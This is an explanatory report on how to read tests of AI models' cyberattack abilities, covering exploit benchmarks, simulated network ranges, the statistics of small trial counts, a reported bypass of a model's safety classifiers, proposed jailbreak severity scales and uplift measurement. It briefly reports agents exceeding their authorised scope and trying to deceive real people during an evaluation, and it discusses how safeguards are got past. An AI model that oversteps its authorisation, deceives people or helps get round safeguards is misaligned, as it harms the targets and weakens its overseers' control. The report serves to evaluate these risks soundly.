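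Lee and Brumley left the protections of Chrome's engine on. They gave each model the patch for a flaw but no proof of concept, and allowed three runs of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process in at least one run for 18 of 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so under the same conditions, though GPT-5.5 did once inside OpenAI's own coding tool. Even this test covered only the engine, so a real attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

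In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, a September benchmark of flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a hint helps. Each task required a particular primitive, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory, and they ran every task with and without a ready-made proof of concept as the hint. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, solved 1 of 20 Windows tasks without the hint and 8 with it. On Linux, it solved 14 of 25 without the hint and 23 with it. Reporting only the combined score of 31 of 45 would omit both the hint and the fact that the tasks stopped at primitives. Jang and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so their scores are a poor guide to the limit of current models.

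| Test | What the model received | What counted as success | Attempts per task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Code, description, triggering input | Running code without permission, through the assigned flaw | 1 | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 with protections off, 45 with them on |
| Lee and Brumley | Description and repair | Full control of the engine's process, protections on | 3, best one counts | Mythos Preview: 18 of 41 |
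| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Repair, then a model-written proof of concept | Reading a secret the engine can't normally reach | 3, best one counts | Mythos Preview: 8 of 18 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Program files before and after the repair, public advisory | An ordinary user gains complete control of the system | 3, best one counts | Mythos Preview: 8 of 21 |
| Jang and colleagues | Description, repair and proof of concept | One specified primitive | 1 | Claude Opus 4.6: 31 of 45 |

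The Windows result is the most worrying in the table because it comes closest to something an attacker could use. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the model worked from compiled programs, and it still produced eight exploits that each gave an ordinary user complete control. The set cost $15,700 in computing charges, or about $2,000 per exploit. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can now do this "with no specialized expertise", but their study didn't test that claim, because Anthropic's own specialists built the test machines, prepared the files and wrote the scripts that gave the model feedback on whether an attempt had worked. Testing the claim would require giving novices the model and observing what they can do with it.

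Anthropic's best-known figure needs even more care. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Mythos Preview had developed working exploits for Firefox's engine 181 times. The test consisted of 250 trials, five for each of 50 kinds of crash, and left out the browser's process sandbox and some other protections. According to Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a security vendor's summary of Anthropic's documentation, the model settled on the same two flaws in nearly every attempt, whichever crash it had started from, and exploited four distinct flaws in all. The 181 successes are therefore good evidence that the model can identify promising flaws and exploit them reliably, but weak evidence about how many different flaws it can exploit.

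### Finding flaws nobody knew about

Carlini and colleagues moved from benchmarks to searching real software because a model that finds a zero-day can't have remembered the answer. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked Mythos Preview, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then filtered out trivial reports. An automatic checker could confirm that memory errors were real. Human contractors reviewed the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

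Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws in this way. The contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. This agreement is encouraging, but Anthropic sent them the reports that looked most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the thousands nobody had checked.

Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so a search of it can't show what share of them a model finds. The number of runs and their total cost are more useful measures. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. But Anthropic couldn't have known in advance which run would succeed, and it made about a thousand of them for just under $20,000 in total. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings.

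Mythos Preview often found a flaw but got no further. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but doesn't give control of it. The model also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did write Linux exploits for an attacker who already has an account on the machine. Its strongest result was on FreeBSD, another operating system, where, with no human help after the first request, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server. The usual protections didn't cover that piece of code, which made the exploit easier to write than most.

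The amount of human help varied by case, which a summary can easily omit. For several browsers, the model built the first exploit components by itself, and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to extend the attack. In one case, this produced a web page that could take over a visitor's operating system.

Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. When it releases a report, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the same file existed in April. Until then, Carlini and colleagues concede, the files could be empty.

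### Attacking a simulated network

AISI's network test, "The Last Ones", comes closer to what a criminal does after the first exploit works. AISI built a small corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. It succeeds only if it completes all 32 steps.

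In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site and which no model had completed before. Anthropic gave this checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so a government that relied on the April result could have underestimated how capable the partners' model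 was.

The ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. They have no active defenders or security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI still reported these limits in July. The model also doesn't have to break into the network first, and the experts who built the range made sure that a complete attack path existed, which may not be true of a well-run company's network. In April, AISI rightly concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

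### What ten attempts can show

Each of AISI's results comes from ten runs, so luck could affect them a lot. A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would complete if someone ran the test thousands of times. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. This range is the exact 95% interval, which excludes rates that would make the result very surprising. For six successes in ten, the interval is 26% to 88%.

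The two intervals overlap heavily, so the jump from 3 to 6 doesn't prove by itself that the newer checkpoint was better. By Fisher's exact test, if the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. Even so, the newer checkpoint probably was better, since it also finished "Cooling Tower", where its predecessor had failed. But AISI would need more than 40 runs of each version to tell a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence.

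Small gaps between rival models deserve the same suspicion, and AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the 32-step range are too close to rank the two. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 first completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 as well.

If a model fails all ten attempts to write an exploit, the test can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the model succeeds a quarter of the time. A model with a true success rate of $p$ fails ten times in a row with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, which drops to 5% only when $p$ reaches about 26%.

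Attackers can also try again. At a true success rate of 7%, the bottom of the interval for the April result, an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once about half the time. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, as in the test ranges. On a real network, the first failure may alert defenders, in which case the success rate for a single attempt matters much more.

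Jang and colleagues found that repeated attempts can solve many more tasks than a single attempt. They ran GPT-5.4 five more times on their 25 Linux tasks, with a proof of concept supplied. It solved between 8 and 13 tasks in each run, but 21 different tasks across the five runs. The best result from several tries shows what a patient attacker might get, while the average shows what to expect from one try. Either is legitimate to report if the reader is told which it is.

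Running more trials doesn't always make a result more general. In most of the 250 trials in Anthropic's Firefox test, the model ended up attacking the same two flaws. If the trials are treated as independent, the success rate is between about 66% and 78%, but that narrow range applies only to those flaws in that test setup. Estimating the success rate for browser flaws in general would require testing more flaws.

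### Why a model may fail a test it could pass

A language model can't run programs by itself. Testers connect it to software, often called a scaffold or harness, that lets it use tools, returns the results and determines when it must stop. When the model fails, the cause may be this software, the instructions or the budget.

In the benchmark by Jang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of 25 Linux tasks in Anthropic's coding tool and 10 in a different one, starting from the same proofs of concept. Lee and Brumley sent models short reminders as they worked, for example to submit what they had so far. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside Chrome's engine for 22 flaws, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. An evaluator testing only one set-up would have reached quite different conclusions about both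 models depending on which set-up they used.

Test scores may understate what a model can do if it gives up early or refuses. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even though the researchers had arranged for the filters to be off, because training can also make a model refuse. Both kinds of failure count as zeros in the results, but a determined user might get past them with better instructions.

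Time limits matter most for the strongest models. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half-hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits at the end. AISI likewise expects its range scores would have kept rising with more than 100 million tokens. In its first attempts at the "Cooling Tower" range in April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office-computer section, and AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, the newer checkpoint finished the range.

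A success in an exploit-writing test is more informative than a failure. If the test was sound, one success proves that the model can write the exploit under those conditions, whereas a failure shows only that it didn't do so with that set-up and budget. An agency that wants to rely on a failure, for instance to clear a model for release, should be able to show that it tried several tools and sets of instructions and spent about as much as a serious attacker would.

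However, no test could refute the claim that a better scaffold would have succeeded. Some of the flaws in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues may also be impossible to exploit, since not all of them have a known exploit. Repeated failure with good tools and a large budget is real evidence, though not proof, that a model can't write an exploit.

### What makes a test report usable

An official who receives a report from a company or a researcher usually can't repeat the whole test, so the report should let someone else check the main steps.

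The raw logs matter most because they record what the testers asked, what the model did and what happened on the target machine. A reviewer can use them to see whether a claimed exploit took control of anything or whether the model found a shortcut. Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts for all the public models they tested, but not for Mythos Preview, so their most striking result is the hardest for outsiders to check. Logs of attacks on unrepaired flaws shouldn't be public, but a developer can show them to a government reviewer in confidence.

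The report should give the number of attempts, including failures, so that readers can tell a dependable ability from one lucky run in a thousand. It should also say whether the headline figure is an average or the best of several tries, exactly which version of the model was tested, and whether its safeguards were on.

When reporting a test, it is easy to leave out human steps, such as choosing the target, supplying a hint, fixing a broken tool or telling the model to keep going, because they feel like preparation. Carlini and colleagues are fairly careful about this, since they separate exploits that the model wrote alone from those that staff developed with it. If an expert's help was essential, the result shows what an expert can do with the model, which is a different risk from a novice doing the same thing.

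A second party should then run the exploit again on a clean machine. *Ulysses* (2026), an October study of attacks on web applications, requires every successful attack to produce a separate script, which the researchers run again on the target to see whether it has the same effect. Xiao and colleagues also recompiled each Windows exploit and ran it on a fresh machine. Both checks can catch accidents and false claims, but the researchers were checking their own claims, so a rerun by CAISI or AISI would be worth more.

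Finally, the report should say who paid for the test, who supplied access and who gains from the answer. Wang and colleagues state that academics designed their benchmark and that developers provided access and helped with some runs. The Mythos Preview results came from work with Anthropic. Developers' involvement doesn't make the results wrong. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5, a rival's public model, scored nearly as well as Anthropic's restricted model, a result Anthropic had no obvious reason to want. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which gathers the public evidence, notes that sceptics have used the similar scores to argue that Anthropic exaggerated. Lee and Brumley's results are a reasonable answer to that argument, at least for exploits against Chrome's engine.

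Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has claimed that Mythos broke into classified systems, which is much more alarming than anything these studies report. Nobody has published the method, so the public can't tell whether the model started outside the systems or with an account on them, whether the defenders were active, how many attempts it had, or how much people helped. It is also unclear whether the model used an exploit as the benchmarks define it, since it could have got in with a stolen password.

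Warner's position gives him access to secret briefings, so he may know of good evidence. Officials with the right clearance therefore have reason to ask for the test report. Until one of them has read it, his claim should carry less weight than AISI's less dramatic result of 3 successes in 10, because that result comes with a description of the test.

### Attacks outside the test environment

Real attackers encounter defenders, confused employees and broken software that tests leave out. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. The passwords Claude reported obtaining sometimes didn't work.

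The models are now old, but the case is still relevant to interpreting the tests. The attackers relied mostly on existing hacking tools, and the model's main contribution was to run them quickly against many targets. A benchmark of exploit writing would not have measured most of that. A model could score poorly at writing new exploits and still be useful to a criminal who attacks companies that use old software and weak passwords.

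In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond what it had authorised during a cybersecurity evaluation and had tried to deceive real people in organisations, according to *Cyber AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026), a note from the risk-intelligence firm RANE. The incident shows agents attempting deception, which is a large part of real intrusions but isn't measured by exploit benchmarks. No criminal directed the agents, so the incident isn't evidence of what attackers are doing with the models.

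Reports of attacks usually come from the developer whose model the attackers used, and they cover only the attacks that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Nobody knows how many other groups tried and gave up, so we can't calculate a success rate from these reports. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine may also leave no record of the model's part in the attack.

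## How much a safeguard bypass proves

Researchers usually switch off a model's safeguards to test how well it writes exploits. Amazon's researchers instead tested the public version of Fable 5 and found a way past some of its safeguards, so their result is evidence about what users can get the model to do.

The bypass Amazon found shows little about the underlying model. The Glasswing partners were already using that model as Mythos 5, and government testers had seen it before launch. The bypass didn't make the model any better at hacking. A bypass would reveal something new about the model only if the unblocked answer was better than anything testers had seen from it before, and nobody has publicly claimed this about Amazon's findings. If the bypass mattered, it was because members of the public could now get something that Anthropic had meant to keep from them. Officials can't tell how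 much the public could get just from knowing that a bypass exists.

One unblocked answer may also overstate what an attacker could get over several weeks. A technique that gets past the classifiers may leave Fable 5's other safeguards intact. Anthropic reviews patterns of use, so an attacker who relies on the technique every day may lose the account before finishing the job.

### Four classes of request

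Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers are meant to stop. It divides cybersecurity requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, removing stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it trusts |
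| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, fixing known flaws | Allow it, apart from occasional mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits the first class because it helps attackers far more than defenders. The company admits that the class is imperfect, since defenders also regularly do some of these things, such as evading detection. The scheme doesn't cover scams that involve no malware, so a user who tricks Fable 5 into writing a fraudulent letter hasn't bypassed its cyber safeguards.

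Finding flaws appears in two classes, and the difference depends on what other models can do, which is hard for a classifier to judge. Two users may send identically worded requests to check different programs, one with a flaw that any scanner would catch and the other with a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. A classifier can't tell these apart from the request alone, and even with the answer it has to estimate whether other models would have found the same flaw. The right class for a request also changes as other models improve.

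### The safety margin

Anthropic uses its safety margin to deal with this uncertainty. Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and nearly all harmful requests score above 60. Blocking only requests above 60 would miss the occasional harmful request that the classifier underrates. The developer can catch most of those by also blocking requests that score between 30 and 60, which is the safety margin, but this blocks many harmless requests too.

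Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and ordinary users notice it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how the classifier switched its writer from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while he was looking up research on bypasses. The developer can also change the margin later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the same design for biology, where the company later adjusted the classifier to block far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

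A large safety margin makes the number of reported bypasses misleading. A developer that blocks many harmless requests gives researchers many more chances to report getting a blocked answer than a less cautious developer that answers those requests. An official who ranked models by the number of reported bypasses could therefore penalise the more cautious developer.

### How far a bypass reaches

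Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses from harmful ones, which may be narrow or universal. A minor bypass gets an answer that was in the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one, but doesn't produce any of the behaviour the safeguards exist to prevent.

The invented suspicion scores show why a bypass that works on a harmless request may not work on a harmful one. Suppose a technique lowers every request's score by 15 points. A harmless request that scored 40 now scores 25 and gets through, while a request for ransomware that scored 95 now scores 80, and the classifier still blocks it. A different technique might hide a request's purpose completely, which would get both requests through. A tester who has seen only the harmless request get through can't tell which kind of technique they have found. The obvious next step is to try it on plainly harmful requests. There is no public account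 of Amazon or the NSA doing this.

Anthropic classes every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor, including Amazon's. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that Amazon's was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Most of what Amazon got does look minor, because other models could find the same flaws. The one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw is harder to classify, because Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk class, and the exception for things that other models can do covers finding flaws, not exploiting them. Anthropic calls the result minor because every model it tried, down to its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. That is a good reason to think the code did little harm, but it is an argument about uplift and doesn't show that the classifier was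 meant to let such code through. The word "minor" fits better if the code only triggered the flaw, as a proof of concept does.

Narrow bypasses can still be dangerous. Anthropic rates them low to moderate in most cases, because an attacker who can get only one kind of help has to do the rest of the attack alone. But a skilled attacker may need only one kind of help, such as an exploit for a program that a particular bank uses. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also warns that limited bypasses remain dangerous in high-risk fields.

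Definitions of a "universal" bypass vary. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls a bypass universal if the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, requires a universal bypass to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests within one field. The companies drafting a common severity scale also want to agree on a definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Until they do, officials told that a model has a universal bypass should ask how many requests the testers tried and in which fields.

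FAR.AI's July results are the best independent evidence on Fable 5's safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, then tried them on four models. They found 448 universal bypasses of xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none for the other two.

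This is reassuring about Fable 5, with some limits. FAR.AI tested the version with the new classifier, so the result doesn't show how the June version would have done. It also used known techniques, and a well-funded attacker can invent others. Within days of the results, an AI Frontiers article co-written by someone who had worked on the research reported that a bypass had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had passed every test, to help with cyberattacks.

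### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Officials and Anthropic had no common measure when they argued on 12 June about how serious Amazon's bypass was. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five bands run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

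To place a bypass in a band, an assessor scores it on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for work at the level of a human expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
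- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, scores 0.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional band. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a bypass that yields a standard database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

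The assessor may raise the band afterwards but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single answer is alarming by itself (for example, one describing a new critical flaw in widely used software), when nobody can fix the bypass soon, or when the bypass becomes worse in combination with others.

The rule against lowering a score works against Anthropic's interest, because it prevents a developer from using its discretion to play down an embarrassing result, but the stop at zero works in its favour. Anthropic drafted the scale just after arguing that Amazon's findings gave attackers nothing new. If its reruns on other models are right, the bypass that led to the export controls would score CJS-0, whatever its marks on the other three axes. The stop at zero is still defensible, because a bypass that gives attackers only what they already have does little direct harm. But it gives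 a lot of power to whoever chooses the tools for comparison, and the draft leaves that choice to the assessor, who will often be the developer.

The arithmetic is also questionable. Adding scores can produce an exponential scale if every point on every axis multiplies the danger by the same factor $k$. With scores $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the danger is then

$$k^a \times k^b \times k^c \times k^d = k^{a+b+c+d}.$$

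Anthropic hasn't shown that a point on one axis is worth the same as a point on another, and it probably isn't. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A public trick that gives beginners slight help with almost any attack scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, laborious technique that produces expert-level exploits for a few kinds of program scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. A government worried about foreign intelligence services would probably fear the second more. The discretion to raise a score helps with such cases, but the result then depends far more on the assessor's judgement than on the sum.

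Scores also go out of date, so an undated score is of little use to an official. If someone posts a secret technique online, its discoverability score goes from 0 to the maximum overnight. Capability gain can fall while discoverability rises, because it is measured against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that would have been a major discovery in 2021 but that every scanner now detects.

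Resilient Cyber criticises the draft by comparing it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used for nearly two decades to rate flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS ratings measure a flaw's severity, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. US federal agencies had to repair flaws by deadlines based on these ratings until the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, replaced that system with one that takes more of the context into account. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because it gives a technique the same score whether the model involved answers customers' questions or can operate a company's servers by itself.

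The same article argues that companies shouldn't control the scale by which others judge their models, and that it would be better for an independent standards body such as OWASP to run it. The author helped found OWASP's competing scoring project, so he has a stake in this too. His complaint is still fair, and involving more companies answers only part of it.

A later version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, has more companies behind it. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores four very similar components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The framework still adds the scores. A capability gain of 3 means that the bypassed model performs about as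 well as one with no safeguards, so the top score now refers directly to the underlying capability. The Forum states that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with a bypass that scores zero, and that a zero doesn't mean the bypass is harmless or that developers can ignore it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

In June, officials worried most about what the next technique might do. Neither scale measures this, because assessors score a technique on what it has been shown to do.

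### Does any bypass show that the barrier has failed?

The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, states the officials' argument well before rejecting it. If a bear gets out of its cage and only eats some flowers, the problem is still that it got out. On this view, it doesn't matter that what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests was harmless, because someone got past a barrier Anthropic had built, and the next person might ask for something worse.

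The harm done in a demonstration is indeed a poor measure of the danger. Responsible testers avoid causing harm, so even a very serious bypass might first be discovered through a harmless example. Engineers treat near misses the same way. If a reactor's emergency valve sticks when nobody needs it, they act on the fault without waiting for an emergency.

thezvi accepts this reasoning for many AI safety problems but thinks it doesn't apply here, because the model was doing defensive work that it was supposed to do. Moussouris makes the same reply. It is only partly convincing, since Anthropic itself says that its safeguards block such behaviour as a precaution and that the technique got around them. The better reply is that the bear had got into a buffer zone, which the keepers had fenced off because they expected some of the fences to fail. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether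 the bear can get to the visitors.

Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If he is right, officials could have known before Amazon's call that Fable 5 had bypasses. They didn't know whether an attacker could find a serious one with reasonable effort.

Some invented numbers show how much a minor bypass should change their minds. Suppose that officials start with a 10% chance that Fable 5 has a serious bypass, meaning one that attackers could realistically find and that would give them abilities older models lack. If there is one, the safeguards are probably weak in other places too, and researchers would report a minor bypass with probability 0.9. But minor bypasses also turn up in good systems, especially those with a large safety margin, so researchers would report one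 with probability 0.6 even if no serious bypass existed. After such a report, the chance of a serious bypass is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.09}{0.63} \approx 14\%.$$

So the bear argument is right that the officials should worry more than before, but it overstates the increase, which should be slight.

Now suppose instead that the researchers use a bypass to make the model do a harmful task that older models can't do. If a serious bypass exists, they might manage this with probability 0.5, since they could also fail to find it. If none exists, such a report could only be a mistake, perhaps because an expert supplied the difficult part or because nobody tested the older models properly. Give that a probability of 0.02. Starting again from 10%, the chance becomes

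$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.05}{0.068} \approx 74\%.$$

The second report is much stronger evidence because it would be so unlikely if the safeguards were sound. The first result depends heavily on the assumption that minor bypasses appear in 60% of sound systems. If the figure were only 10%, a report of one would raise the chance of a serious bypass from 10% to 50%, and the officials' alarm would be much easier to defend. Anthropic says that such bypasses are common in every developer's models. It has an interest in saying so, but independent testers could easily check the claim by testing several models with comparable safeguards and counting the bypasses.

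The starting estimate also matters. An official who already put the chance of a serious bypass at 50% would raise it to 60% after hearing of a minor one. Most of that official's worry would have come from earlier beliefs about the model and the company rather than from Amazon's report. Even a 14% chance might justify some action if the possible harm is great enough, so the calculation alone doesn't show that the order was wrong. It does show that officials who spoke of "proof" needed more than a minor bypass. The NSA may have given them more, but the public evidence shows only a minor bypass.

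thezvi proposes an experiment that could produce the stronger kind. Testers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it with Fable 5 and the reported technique, while others tried with the two older models. If the first group did no better, the technique would have added nothing on that task.

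A failed attempt would also be informative. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that officials hear of a minor bypass and then capable testers try and fail to get the model to do anything that older models can't. If the two results are independent apart from their common cause, the chance of a serious bypass falls from 14% to about 8%, which is lower than it was before the first report. Officials had no time for such an experiment on the afternoon of 12 June, but they probably did during the 18 days the controls lasted.

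## Measuring what a model adds to older tools

Anthropic argued that Amazon's findings gave attackers nothing new. Checking such a claim requires comparing what attackers can do with the model to what they could already do without it.

A model's counterfactual uplift is an attacker's chance of success with the model and existing tools, minus the same attacker's chance with existing tools alone.

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model and existing tools}) - P(\text{success with existing tools})$$

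An uplift figure applies only to a particular attacker, task, deadline and budget. Suppose computer science students with a weekend and $200 can exploit a certain browser flaw 3% of the time with today's tools, and 15% of the time if they also have a new model. Their uplift is 12 percentage points. An intelligence agency with a month might go from 90% to 95% with the same model, an uplift of only 5 points.

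A model's test score does not measure uplift, although researchers sometimes use it that way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, estimates uplift from how well models solve capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No people took part, so the tests could not compare how people perform with and without a model. A model could score well on puzzles that free tools solve just as easily, and it would then provide no uplift on them.

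*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured both the quality of model-assisted plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and how much the model added to a search engine. The participants had a little scientific training. Some had only a search engine, some had a model from the start, and some made a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Model-assisted plans sometimes contained expert-level instructions in all four fields, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

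Most of these researchers work or used to work at Amazon. They recommend choosing the attacker, the baseline, the scope of the attack and the decision rule before the test starts. They write that red-teaming can prove a dangerous ability exists but can't, by itself, show how much that ability helps people. Amazon's report on Fable 5, as Moussouris described it, was red-teaming of this kind.

### Choosing the baseline

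A model's uplift can appear large or nonexistent depending on whether it is compared with a free download, a hired expert, or something in between.

If a working exploit for a flaw is already online, a model that writes another one adds little. When nobody had published one, unskilled attackers used to need a better programmer to write it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), points out that an AI coding agent can now write and run such code on demand.

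Scanners and fuzzers are a suitable baseline for finding flaws, but they don't write exploits. How much a model adds to them depends on how thoroughly people have already searched the program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by someone with a background in penetration testing, describes two cases. When the maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had it scanned with Mythos Preview, the model found one minor vulnerability, after other AI tools had already found a dozen or more. In Firefox, Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 security bugs its developers fixed in April. Someone who tested the model only on cURL would conclude that it adds almost nothing.

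Testers who measure a new model against an older hosted one should compare what users can actually get from each. If GPT-5.5 refuses a request, an attacker can't count on its help, even if it would do the work with its safeguards off. An open-weight model is a more reliable baseline because attackers can keep using their own copies.

Testers should also compare the models on each step of an attack. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the contractor Booz Allen, reports that only one of 18 models tested could carry out a complete attack, but many of the others could find vulnerabilities, write exploits or gain access. The leading model's uplift is therefore large for an attacker who wants the whole attack automated and may be small for one who needs only an exploit.

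HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, describes a Stanford study in which ten professional testers and six AI systems attacked a live university network of about 8,000 machines. One AI system came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but the best human scored 17% higher. A rich attacker who can hire someone that good may gain little new ability from the AI system, though it could still save time and money. The system would add much more to what an attacker could do without the money to hire such a person.

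The right baseline is the best set of tools that the relevant attacker could realistically get and use. An official worried about teenagers should leave out the private tools of intelligence agencies, which belong in the baseline only when those agencies are the concern. Developers have an incentive to pick a strong baseline, which makes their model look harmless, while a government defending a restriction has an incentive to pick a weak one. The choice of baseline also determines a bypass's capability-gain score on Anthropic's severity scale.

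### Anthropic's reruns of Amazon's findings

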